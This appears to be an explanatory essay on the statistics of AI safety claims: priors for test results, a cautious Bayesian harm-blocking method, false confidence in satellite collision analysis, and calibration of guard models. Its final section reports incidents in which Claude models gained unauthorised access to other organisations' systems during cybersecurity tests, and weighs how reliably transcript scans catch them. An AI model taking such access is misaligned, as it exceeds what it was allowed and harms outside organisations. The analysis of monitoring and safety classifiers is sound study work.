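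If one test fails, the required total rises to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst prior. The assessor must also state beliefs about at least three ranges of failure rates, because with only two, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many tests succeed.

Salako and Zhao drop the assumption that tests are independent. In their model, one failure can make another more likely, so successes and failures cluster. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 would then have a 99.98% chance of passing any number of tests.

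They found that with even a 5% suspicion of clustering, more clean tests can eventually lower the worst-case credence in safety. One of their priors starts with 63% credence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. With the 5% suspicion, their formula gives a worst-case credence of 79% after 10,000 clean tests, but about 17% after a million.

The credence falls because a million successes in a row would be surprising even from a good system, unless its failure rate were far below 1 in 10,000. Such a run would be unsurprising if the tests were too easy or the labeller was missing failures. An assessor who can rule out those explanations avoids the problem. Preliminary results suggest that the problem is also much smaller if the assessor assigns some probability to the software being perfect.

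### A cautious but plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar caution to single actions while an AI system is running. It considers several theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the theories' estimates of an action's risk are averaged, low estimates from the wrong theories can outweigh a correct high one. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one, but using it could let a single implausible theory block every action. The method therefore uses the highest estimate among theories that remain plausible given the data.

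Their first theorem assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed source. For each action, the system finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once there is enough data, this theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed.

The second theorem allows observations to depend on each other, and it holds at every step:

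1. The system ranks its theories from most to least probable, given the data so far.
2. It keeps each theory whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It blocks an action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above a chosen limit.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never eliminated, so the highest estimate among the remaining theories is always at least the true probability of harm. This holds because the chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

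In the running example, the two theories might be that a prompt is ordinary and that it is hard. If δ is 5% and one prompt in 1,000 is hard, α must be just under 0.00005. If the first draft passes, the probability that the prompt is hard falls to 0.00002, so the system drops that theory and estimates the risk at 0.001%. If the first draft is rejected and the second passes, the probability is 0.0004, so the system keeps the theory and has to assume a 51% risk. Bayes' rule gives a risk of 0.02% for the same output. With a 10% limit on risk, the system would block every output that followed a rejection, about 5% of the total.

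An operator who believed one prompt in 100,000 was hard would get the same result. The smaller prior makes both α and the posterior probability 100 times smaller, so the system keeps and drops the same theories. The bound therefore avoids the sensitivity to the prior shown in the table above, but does so by treating nearly all redrafted outputs as dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game. In each round, a player chooses one of ten slot machines, and a machine that pays out more than a certain amount explodes and ends the game. There are 1,024 possible theories of how the payouts depend on the machines' features, and the player learns from each result. With a low α, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Middle values performed about as well as averaging the risk over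 all theories with the ordinary posterior, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment doesn't show a practical advantage over that average.

The main objection is that the method requires the true theory to be on the list and have a nonzero prior probability. The real world is unlikely to match any theory on a list short enough to compute with. In the running example, the list might have no theory that includes trick prompts, for which the checker passes every unsafe draft. An unsafe answer to a trick prompt would then pass the first time, and the system would estimate its risk at 0.001%.

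Bengio and colleagues note that if the prior excludes the true theory, their convergence result can be adapted to the theories that best predict the data. But a theory can predict ordinary data well and still be wrong about rare harms. The paper lists the need to include the true theory among its open problems, along with excessive caution and the difficulty of computing the probabilities for realistic systems.

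### Reporting a range

Another option is to report the full range of probabilities that defensible priors would give. For the output after four rejections, this might be 1.4% to 38%. The range is enough for some decisions. An operator who sends every output with a risk above 1% to a human would send this one under any of the three priors. If the limit were 10%, the decision would depend on the prior, and better data on hard prompts would be worth collecting.

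New information can have the strange effect of turning an exact probability into a range. Suppose an evaluator knows that 0.1% of all outputs are unsafe and that 2% of requests are in French, but has no idea how language affects safety. Before learning the language of the next request, the evaluator can put the probability that its output is unsafe at exactly 0.1%. If the request turns out to be in French, that probability could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, and if it isn't, the range is 0% to 0.102%.

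Statisticians call this *dilation*. Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, gives an example in which the probability of an event is known to be exactly 90%, but after learning a second fact, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. The evaluator could avoid dilation by ignoring the language of the request and keeping the 0.1%, but would need to justify this.

### The case for bounds that need no prior

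Frequentists can avoid all these choices. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound on the unsafe rate that is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. A developer and a critic will compute the same bound from the same tests, even if they disagree about how safe the system is. With a Bayesian method, a developer who wants approval can adjust the prior. If the prior is wrong, Bayes' rule doesn't limit how often the resulting safety claims will be false.

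Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, show that this can happen even with a prior that looks neutral. When two satellites are about to pass close together, analysts use tracking data to estimate the distance between them and compute the probability of a collision. As the data get worse, this probability first rises, as one would expect. Beyond a certain point it falls, because the estimate is spread over such a large area that little of it lies in the small region where the satellites would collide.

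The highest collision probability that analysts can compute, even when their best estimate is a direct hit, is

1 − e^(−R² / 2S²)

where R is the combined radius of the satellites and S is the uncertainty in their relative position (its standard deviation in each direction). If S is ten times R, this is 0.5%. The analysts will then always be at least 99.5% sure that the satellites are safe, including when they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues report that ratios above ten are normal.

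Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. When S is ten times R, this threshold detects 91% of impending collisions. The share drops to 65% at 20 times and to zero above about 34 times.

The *false confidence theorem* generalises the problem to any method that spreads probability smoothly over the possible values of an unknown quantity, as most Bayesian posteriors do. For any such method, there is a false statement about the quantity to which the method will give at least 99% probability in at least 99.9% of repeated studies. Such a statement exists for any other pair of percentages below 100%.

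The proof starts with a region around the true value, small enough that the posterior will nearly always assign it less than 1% probability. The posterior then assigns more than 99% probability to the false statement that the true value is outside the region. More data don't remove the problem, because one can always draw a smaller region.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, trace the satellite problem to the prior. Analysts in effect treat every relative position as equally likely, which favours large distances because there is more area far from a satellite than close to it. In one of their examples, the satellites collide if they come within 2 units of each other, the measured distance is 5, and the measurement error is 2.5. The Bayesian probability of a collision is about 5%, while a frequentist method that works directly with the distance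 gives 22% confidence in a collision.

They also simulated satellites that were only just on course to collide. As the measurements became noisier, the Bayesian method gave more and more confidence that the satellites would not collide. At every noise level, the frequentist method gave more than 95% confidence in safety only about 5% of the time.

Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each satellite that contains its true position with 99.9% confidence, and moving a satellite whenever two regions overlap. If the tracking errors have the assumed distribution, at most 0.23% of encounters will end in an undetected collision. Poorer data make the regions larger, which leads to more manoeuvres instead of more confidence that the satellites will miss each other.

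### How Bayesians reply

One reply is that the theorem is close to trivial. Before someone fires a gun at a wall, it is reasonable to be almost certain that the bullet will miss any given tiny circle. Drawing the circle around the bullet hole afterwards doesn't show that this belief was a mistake. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, acknowledges that this is partly why statisticians mostly haven't taken the theorem very seriously.

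He then tries to identify which statements it affects in practice. Under a simple model, these include statements that the true value lies outside a convex region (one without dents or holes). "The satellites will not collide" is such a statement, because it means that their relative position lies outside a disc. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) also rejects the charge of triviality and gives an example with an ordinary-looking hypothesis.

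Despite the theorem, a Bayesian safety claim can be as reliable as a frequentist one. In the running example, suppose the true unsafe rate is just above 0.1%. With a uniform prior, an evaluator would reach 95% credence in a rate below 0.1% only after 3,000 tests with no failures, which would happen about 5% of the time, the same error rate as with the frequentist bound.

The probability for a single output may be more vulnerable to false confidence. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the more extreme cases involve non-linear functions of several unknown quantities. The formula for a passed draft, pb / (pb + (1 − p)a), is such a function. An engineer can check for the problem by choosing dangerous values of p, a and b, simulating the data they would produce, and counting how often the calculation would classify the output as safe.

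The deeper disagreement is about which cases to count. Suppose there are a million encounters with poor tracking data, and 100 of them will end in a collision. An analyst who calls every encounter safe is right 99.99% of the time but misses every collision. A frequentist judges the method by the 100 collisions, where it always fails, while a Bayesian considers all million encounters and assigns each a 0.01% probability of collision, which is correct for someone who can't tell them apart.

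The Bayesian answer depends on the prior matching the real frequency of collisions. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) concedes that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. The usual satellite calculation doesn't meet this condition. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, show that it contains a hidden uniform prior. That prior may reasonably express ignorance, but that doesn't mean satellites approach each other at every distance equally often.

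The difference matters when analysts combine probabilities over time. For the Hubble Space Telescope, the computed collision probabilities from 2021 to 2024 combine to about 1.2%. Morris and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of such telescopes that would be hit. Similarly, if an operator adds up the output probabilities of a million AI answers to predict how many are unsafe, the total is a reliable forecast only if the prior matches the real share of hard prompts.

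An operator can also have good reason to act on a low probability. If a collision would be more than 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, it makes sense to move the satellite when the probability is 1 in 10,000, which is a typical threshold. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman argue that operators should apply their threshold in the same way whether the data are good or poor. They think operators need positive evidence of danger before making a manoeuvre, because manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's work and can go wrong. They also found that the proposed alternatives would considerably increase operators' workload.

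But they agree that a low probability based on poor data doesn't show that a satellite is safe. If we know only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park, they are probably not next to each other, but nobody has checked. Likewise, if an AI operator deletes the rejection logs, the 0.052% that then applies to every output is correct on average, but it is low partly because the operator deleted the evidence.

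Frequentist guarantees aren't enough either. Balch and colleagues accept that a method can have good error rates and still give absurd answers in particular cases, as the evaluator who rolled a die did. A statistical method should also avoid false confidence, but one that does may still be useless.

### Stating which uses are safe

As a compromise, Grünwald proposes that analysts may use a probability that is not strictly correct if they state which types of prediction it is safe for. He calls a probability safe for a type of prediction if those predictions turn out as well, on average, as they would if the probability were true.

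In the French example, the evaluator can safely keep using 0.1% for every output if an unsafe answer does the same harm in every language, because the average harm will then be what the evaluator expects, however language and safety are related. If the French requests come from a hospital, where an unsafe answer does more harm, the average harm could be much higher than expected, so it is no longer safe to use 0.1% for every output.

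Grünwald imagines every statistical analysis coming with a "safety statement" that lists the conclusions people can safely draw from it. In the running example, the statement could describe 0.052% as safe for predicting how many of next year's outputs will be unsafe, provided that one prompt in 1,000 is still hard, but not safe for deciding which outputs to hold back for review. Grünwald admits his theory is still too complicated for such statements to become normal practice, but hopes it can be simplified.

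## Checking output probabilities against what happens

Suppose an engineer estimates that an AI's answer has a 3% probability of being unsafe, and a reviewer then finds it unsafe. The estimate may still have been right, because about three in every hundred answers with that probability are expected to be unsafe. A single case can refute only an estimate of 0% or 100%, and finding this answer safe wouldn't have confirmed the 3% either.

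Many forecasts are easier to test together than one is alone. If the engineer gives 3% to each of 1,000 answers, about 30 of them should be unsafe. If reviewers find 60, the forecasts were almost certainly too low. If the answers were independent and the 3% forecasts were right, the chance of finding that many would be less than one in a million. Deciding which answers to count together is the hard part.

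### One output in many groups

About 0.05% of all the outputs the assistant returns are unsafe, but among those returned after exactly four rejected drafts, the rate is about 38%. An answer returned after four rejections belongs to both groups, and both rates are correct for their groups. The answer also belongs to groups defined by topic, language or length, each with its own rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these groups the *reference class problem*.

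Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem. Dawid imagines an insurer that wants to know the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. The insurer can look at people of Sam's age and sex, then at those who also smoke and exercise as he does. Each added detail shrinks the group, until only Sam remains. Dawid sees little evidence that the death rate would stabilize as the group shrinks.

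Sometimes neither group is narrower than the other. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his other exams, and 40% of other students fail statistics. Either figure could serve as his risk of failing, but neither is based on everything known about him and the exam. An engineer has the same problem when someone asks an assistant about a drug dose in French, if the assistant rarely gives unsafe answers in French but often gives them about drug doses.

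Dawid calls this approach "group to individual" because it takes a rate from a group and applies it to one member. A frequentist can do this only if the members are alike in every relevant way, while a Bayesian needs only to lack information that tells them apart. An engineer who hasn't seen the log can reasonably apply the 0.05% rate to every output, but can't keep doing so after reading about the four rejections.

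### From individual forecasts to groups

Dawid also describes the opposite approach, "individual to group". The forecaster gives each case a probability by any method, and an evaluator then compares the forecasts with what happened in various groups of cases. Neither of them has to assume that a single case has a true probability.

The simplest test is whether the average forecast matches the overall share of unsafe outputs. A forecaster who gives every output a 0.052% chance of being unsafe passes it. Over 10 million outputs, these forecasts add up to about 5,200 unsafe ones, close to the actual number. But among the 240 or so outputs that follow exactly four rejections, they add up to less than one unsafe output, although about 90 will be unsafe.

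A stricter test is *calibration*, which compares forecasts with outcomes separately for each forecast value. The constant forecast also passes this test, because it has only one value. Dawid compares it to a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every other day. That forecaster fails if the test covers only odd-numbered days, because it rains on either all of them or none.

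Dawid's strictest test covers every group of cases that an evaluator could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. He proves that if two forecasters with the same information both pass this test, their forecasts must converge over an infinite sequence. But a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the result doesn't determine the probability for any particular case. No fixed forecasting rule can guarantee a pass whatever happens.

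Two forecasters with different information can both pass this check and still disagree, as when one gives 0.052% and the other 38% after four rejections. The log-based probabilities also average 0.052% over all outputs. Dawid notes that more detailed information is better in principle but makes forecasts harder to check. An operator might therefore use only the number of rejections, not the full text of every draft, to keep the groups large enough to test.

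### Multicalibration and the Brier score

*Multicalibration* is a version of these tests for limited data. It requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a list chosen in advance, and the groups may overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 outputs a 10% probability of being unsafe, and 20 turn out to be unsafe. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but if 18 of the unsafe outputs are among 100 medical answers and two are among 100 office answers, the forecasts aren't multicalibrated for topic. The forecaster can correct this by giving medical answers 18% and office answers 2%.

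The *Brier score* shows how much this helps. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an unsafe output counts as 1 and a safe one as 0. Lower scores are better. The original forecasts score

(20 × 0.9² + 180 × 0.1²) / 200 = 0.09

The corrected forecasts have a Brier score of 0.0836. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones, so it can distinguish the useful forecaster from the one who always gives the overall rate.

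In the running example, giving every output a 0.052% probability of being unsafe results in a Brier score of 0.00052. Basing the probability on the number of rejections results in a score of 0.00028, which is 46% lower. But giving every output a 0% probability results in the same score as giving every output 0.052%. When unsafe outputs are this rare, the Brier score barely penalises a claim that they never occur.

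*Log loss* penalises forecasters more the lower the probability they gave to what happened. It is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. When an output is unsafe, the log loss is 3.5 if the forecast risk was 3%, 6.9 if it was 0.1%, and infinite if it was 0%. Evaluators of rare harms should therefore report log loss alongside the Brier score.

### When two forecasters disagree

Two forecasters can both have good records and still give very different probabilities for the same cases. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that the forecasters can use data to resolve most such disagreements. They first choose ε, the smallest difference in probability that matters, and α, a share of cases small enough to ignore. They then repeat four steps.

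1. They find the cases where their forecasts differ by more than ε. If these make up less than α of all cases, they stop.
2. They divide these cases into a group where the first forecaster gave the higher probability and a group where the second did.
3. In each group, they compare each forecaster's average with the actual rate. They choose the group and forecaster for which the share of cases times the squared gap is largest.
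4. That forecaster shifts every forecast in the group by the gap.

This works because the two averages in each group differ by more than ε, so at least one is wrong by at least ε/2. Correcting it lowers that forecaster's Brier score by the group's share of cases times the square of that error. The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when the forecasters agree on nearly all cases.

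Suppose one analyst gives every output a 0.052% probability of being unsafe, and another bases the probability on the number of rejections before the output. They choose an ε of 10 percentage points and an α of 0.05%. At first they disagree by more than ε about all outputs that follow four or more rejections, which are 0.093% of the total. In the data, 51% of these outputs are unsafe, so the first analyst raises those forecasts to 51%. The analysts now agree to within ε about outputs that follow five or more rejections. They still disagree about those that follow exactly four, for which the first analyst gives 51% and the second gives 38%. But these are only 0.0024% of outputs, which is less than α, so the procedure stops.

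Roth and colleagues discuss this limitation using the example of Kasey, one of the few people on whom two models still disagree. They can't tell him his true probability. But because there are few people like him, an institution can refer them all to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast is better for them. An AI operator could likewise send every output that follows exactly four rejections to a human reviewer, about 24 reviews per million outputs.

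The procedure produces agreement, but the agreed answer isn't necessarily true. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Nobody could use rainfall records to tell these worlds apart.

The forecasters also need to accept the same set of data that neither used to build their forecasts, and they may need a lot of it. The number of cases that guarantees success is proportional to 1/(α³ε²), which is about 800 billion for the two analysts before constant factors. This is a worst-case figure for any pair of models, and measuring the unsafe rate in one known group takes far fewer cases.

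### Choosing groups that matter for a decision

Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. In his account, every probability comes from a prediction method, made up of a way to describe the case and a rule that turns the description into a number. Even the one-in-six chance of rolling a given number on a die depends on describing the die as fair and ignoring how it is thrown. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases, and people should choose one that is calibrated on the sets they care about.

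For Höltgen, these are sets of cases with equal stakes, because the total harm then depends only on how many go wrong. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a harm of 1 and getting wet is a harm of 3. Taking an umbrella is then worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 25%. A person who follows this rule can predict the total harm correctly if the forecasts are right on average both for the days above 25% and for the days below it.

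In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) define a similar requirement, *decision calibration*, which means that decision makers can correctly predict their average losses from the forecasts. They also give an algorithm for achieving it. Achieving decision calibration takes much less data than full calibration when there are many possible outcomes, such as different skin diseases, but only a few possible actions. They warn that it guarantees nothing about individual decisions.

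In the running example, the operator who sends every output with a risk above 1% to a human would hold back the outputs that follow three or more rejections, about 0.11% of the total. About 45% of the held outputs and 0.004% of the released ones would be unsafe. The operator needs only these two averages to be accurate for this decision.

This answer works less well when grave decisions are rare. Höltgen accepts that a few decisions about breast cancer treatment are too few to expect calibration. He thinks a good record elsewhere still gives some reason to trust the forecast, but that more caution may be sensible.

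### How many outputs a test needs

Only about 240 in 10 million outputs follow exactly four rejections, so the developer's 3,000 tests would have a 93% chance of including none of them. If reviewers labelled all 240 and found 91 unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate would run from about 32% to 44%. This would rule out the 11% and 1.4% that come from assuming fewer hard prompts.

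Even 30 of these outputs would usually be enough to tell whether 38% or 11% are unsafe, since reviewers would expect to find about 11 unsafe answers in the first case and three in the second. Labelling them takes little work because the log shows which outputs to label, but the assistant has to answer about 1.2 million requests to produce 30. Checking each topic separately would take longer still, since dividing the 240 outputs evenly among ten topics would leave only 24 for each.

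The released outputs have the opposite problem. There are millions of them, but with only 0.004% of them unsafe, reviewers would have to read 75,000 to find about three that are. If the reviewers also wrongly flagged one safe output in 1,000, those three would be mixed in with about 75 false alarms.

A forecaster who gives many different probabilities is harder to test than one who gives a few, because each value must be checked against its own set of cases. Zhao and colleagues point out that the easiest forecaster to certify is one who always gives the same number, but such a forecaster is useless in practice. Höltgen calculates that if a method's forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points on average, at most about 11% of samples of 200 cases would make the error look smaller than five points. A few hundred cases can therefore reveal large errors, but they provide little evidence about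 a rate of 0.05%.

### How well safety classifiers are calibrated

Many checkers are *guard models*, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Researchers can read a probability for each label from the model's output. They usually test these probabilities with the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, they group verdicts by the model's confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 verdicts with 70% confidence and gets 65% of them right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

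*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4 points for judging users' prompts and 11.4 points for judging responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence and were wrong more often than that confidence implied.

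Newer models have similar problems. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table gives the calibration errors of six of the models in percentage points.

| Guard model | Average calibration error | Lowest and highest error on one dataset | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9 to 16.0 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
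| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5 to 26.6 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 2.5 to 21.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4 to 27.1 | 0.13 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 to 26.9 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8 | 3.3 to 65.4 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 models at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but its probabilities were among the less reliable. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B had similar Brier scores, but Llama Guard 4's log loss was four times as high, which suggests it was extremely confident in some mistakes. The error of every model in the table depended heavily on the dataset, so an average over benchmarks is a poor guide to the error in a new setting.

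Calibration error also varies with the source of the text. In Liu and colleagues' tests with jailbreak prompts, the WildGuard model's calibration error was 9.2 points on responses from one language model and 37.3 points on responses from another. When it judged the prompts themselves, it detected harmful ones well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9 points.

A guard model may also label a safe response unsafe because the prompt is unsafe. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with both safe and unsafe prompts. The share of responses labelled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts for Qwen3Guard and 6 points higher for LLaDA-Guard.

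*CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guard model's verdict is correct. On 13 held-out datasets, even the best combination had an average calibration error of 20.6 points. Adding a second model to check the first therefore doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities.

A low calibration error can also mislead when unsafe cases are rare. In the running example, giving every returned output a 0% probability of being unsafe produces an error of only 0.05 points, far lower than that of any model in the table. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a detector of malicious instructions whose error was 6 points over all inputs but 91 points over the attacks alone. Some of the 91-point error is unavoidable, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives low probabilities to attacks that look harmless. But the overall error can still hide nearly all of a detector's failures.

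The best results come from *ProbGuard*, which estimates the chance that an unfinished response will become unsafe. On one dataset, its calibration error was 2.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the strongest existing method. But *ProbGuard* checked its forecasts against another model's verdicts on 16 sampled continuations, so the result depends on that model's accuracy. Sixteen samples are also too few to measure a small risk in a single case, because a response with a 3% risk would produce 16 safe continuations 61% of the time.

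### Recalibration and its limits

*Recalibration* adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining the model. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, which engineers choose using labelled examples. If T is 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91%, and all other probabilities also move towards 50%. Their order stays the same, so the method can correct general overconfidence without changing any verdicts.

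Liu and colleagues chose T for each guard model on one small dataset and applied it to others. On responses, this reduced the average calibration error for eight of the nine models, usually by one to three points, but raised it for the best-calibrated model from 11.4 to 14.5 points. They also tried a method that needs no labels and corrects for the model's verdict on a blank input. It helped five of six models on prompts, but on responses it raised the same model's error from 11.4 to 33.3 points.

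Another kind of recalibration corrects for a change in how common unsafe cases are. LLaDA-Guard, for instance, calculates its probabilities as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common. A 90% probability that a text is unsafe is then odds of 9 to 1. If only one text in 1,000 is unsafe, the odds become 9 to 999, and the probability is 0.9%. This correction works only if the mix of texts within each group, safe and unsafe, stays the same.

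Neither method can add information that the guard model's probabilities lack. If the model gives the same probability to an answer that passed the first time and to one that followed eleven rejections, changing T will change both probabilities by the same amount. The engineer has to recalibrate separately for different numbers of rejections, which requires labelled outputs from each group.

The labels also limit what a calibration check can show. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes datasets that record one label per case from those that record how reviewers were divided. If three out of ten reviewers consider an answer unsafe, the majority label is "safe". A model that gives such answers a near-0% probability of being unsafe can be calibrated against majority labels, even though 30% of reviewers consider them unsafe.

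Recalibration can also become outdated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, warns that calibration deteriorates faster than accuracy when the data change. An operator who watches only accuracy may miss the problem. In the guide's worked example, the model became underconfident, so engineers can't assume that lowering a model's confidence will help.

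*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows that the kind of change matters a lot. In one test, requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the total, and only 75% of the answers the system accepted were correct. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

Reweighting doesn't help if the requests look the same but the correct answers have changed. After a 5% change, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the share of correct answers to 91% but roughly halved the number of requests the system answered. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring with 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

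## How the two readings get confused in risk reports

### What researchers believe about a 95% interval

In 2014 the psychologist Rink Hoekstra and three colleagues published a survey of how 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers read confidence intervals. The first-year students had not yet studied statistical inference. Each person read that an experiment had produced a 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4, and marked six statements about it as true or false.

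All six statements were false, but students and researchers both accepted more than three on average. One statement gave a 95% probability that the true mean lay between 0.1 and 0.4, which is the conclusion Neyman ruled out. According to another, if the researchers kept repeating the experiment, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of the repetitions. This makes no sense under any definition of probability, because neither the true mean nor those two limits would change. Of 151 more experienced respondents, 63% accepted this statement. People who rated their own expertise highly did little better than others.

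The answers were also inconsistent. If the mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, it has at least a 95% probability of being above zero. Only 51% of the experienced respondents who accepted the claim about the interval also accepted the one about zero.

In 2015, the psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich argued that the respondents may have had another legitimate meaning of "probability" in mind. On their reading, someone who is "95% confident" in a statement treats it as a random pick from a population of statements, 95% of which are accurate, and has no other basis for judging it.

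The survey team replied that the data didn't fit this defence. A respondent who read the survey as Miller and Ulrich suggested would accept five of the statements and reject the nonsensical one about repeating the experiment. Only seven of the 151 experienced respondents answered this way.

The team also argued that people usually have another basis for judging an interval. Suppose ten measurements have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives the 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4. A reliable source then reports that the true standard deviation is 0.15. The sample overstated the spread by 40%, so the interval is too wide, and 99.8% of intervals that are too wide by this much contain the true mean. The same interval therefore belongs to one group with a 95% success rate and another with a 99.8% success rate.

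This doesn't require knowing the true standard deviation. For any width cutoff, intervals wider than the cutoff will contain the true mean more than 95% of the time, and narrower ones less often. The width provides information about the particular case, as the distance between the bubbles did for the lost submersible.

Miller and Ulrich's reading therefore works only for someone who knows nothing else about the interval, not even its width.

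Morey and colleagues advise against using confidence interval theory to justify any interval. A 2017 commentary on their paper suggests that the distinction may make little practical difference if the prior is uninformative and people use the interval only as a range of values. The running example supports this for the procedure, since both methods put the upper bound on the assistant's unsafe rate at about 0.1%. The practical harm comes from applying that 0.1% to a single answer.

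### A formula that seems to describe one answer

Mathematical notation can cause this mistake even in a paper whose method is sound. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, describe a way to make a model's answers vaguer until enough of them are correct. For a question about the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the method replaces "Kyiv" with "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". They state the goal as

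P(T(y) is factually correct) ≥ 1 − α

where y is the model's response and T is the rewriting step. The formula makes sense if y is a response that the model has yet to draw. A reader with the finished sentence about Litman on the screen may take it as the probability that this sentence is true. In the repeated-sampling sense, that probability is already 0 or 1.

The guarantee that Jiang and colleagues actually use comes from learn-then-test calibration:

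P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

R is the average error rate over questions after rewriting, and the random element is the set of questions the engineers used for calibration. The goal uses α for the tolerated share of wrong responses, but the guarantee uses ε for that share and α for the chance that the calibration data lead to a bad threshold.

The difference can be large. Jiang and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.55 to 0.95 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. Even the strictest value allows 55% of the answers to be wrong. But if α were 5%, someone who took the meaning of α from the goal would think each answer had a 95% chance of being right.

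A correct reading is that, with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration questions, at most a share ε of the answers to similar questions will be wrong.

Jiang and colleagues then used the calibration results to set confidence levels from "guess" to "certain", and trained models to rewrite single claims at these levels. At the level "confident", one model changed the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994 to the claim that his birthday is not a common one. The word "confident" reflects average accuracy over many questions, not the probability that the claim about Díaz is true. That average may not apply to biographies, because the training questions came from other datasets.

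### When a scan finds nothing more

A checker that catches 99% of unsafe drafts can still pass drafts that have an even chance of being unsafe, as happened with the hard prompts, so it is a mistake to read the 99% as the probability that a passed draft is safe. The same mistake is possible when a developer searches its records for incidents and finds nothing new.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents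 again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search caught four out of four incidents, but the exact binomial method gives only a 95% lower bound of 47% on its detection rate, so a reader can't conclude that it catches every such incident. If it catches half of them, a fifth incident would have had an even chance of being missed. The 47% bound also holds only if the four incidents are typical. Earlier searches had already found them, so they may be easier to find than any that remain.

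Anthropic correctly worded its result as a statement about what the scan found. Shortening it to "there were no other incidents" would be a mistake.

The number of runs needs to be checked as carefully as the number of incidents. In a follow-up letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar's office asked what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. But all three happened in tests built by one outside partner, so the rate in that partner's tests is higher if the total includes tests from other sources.

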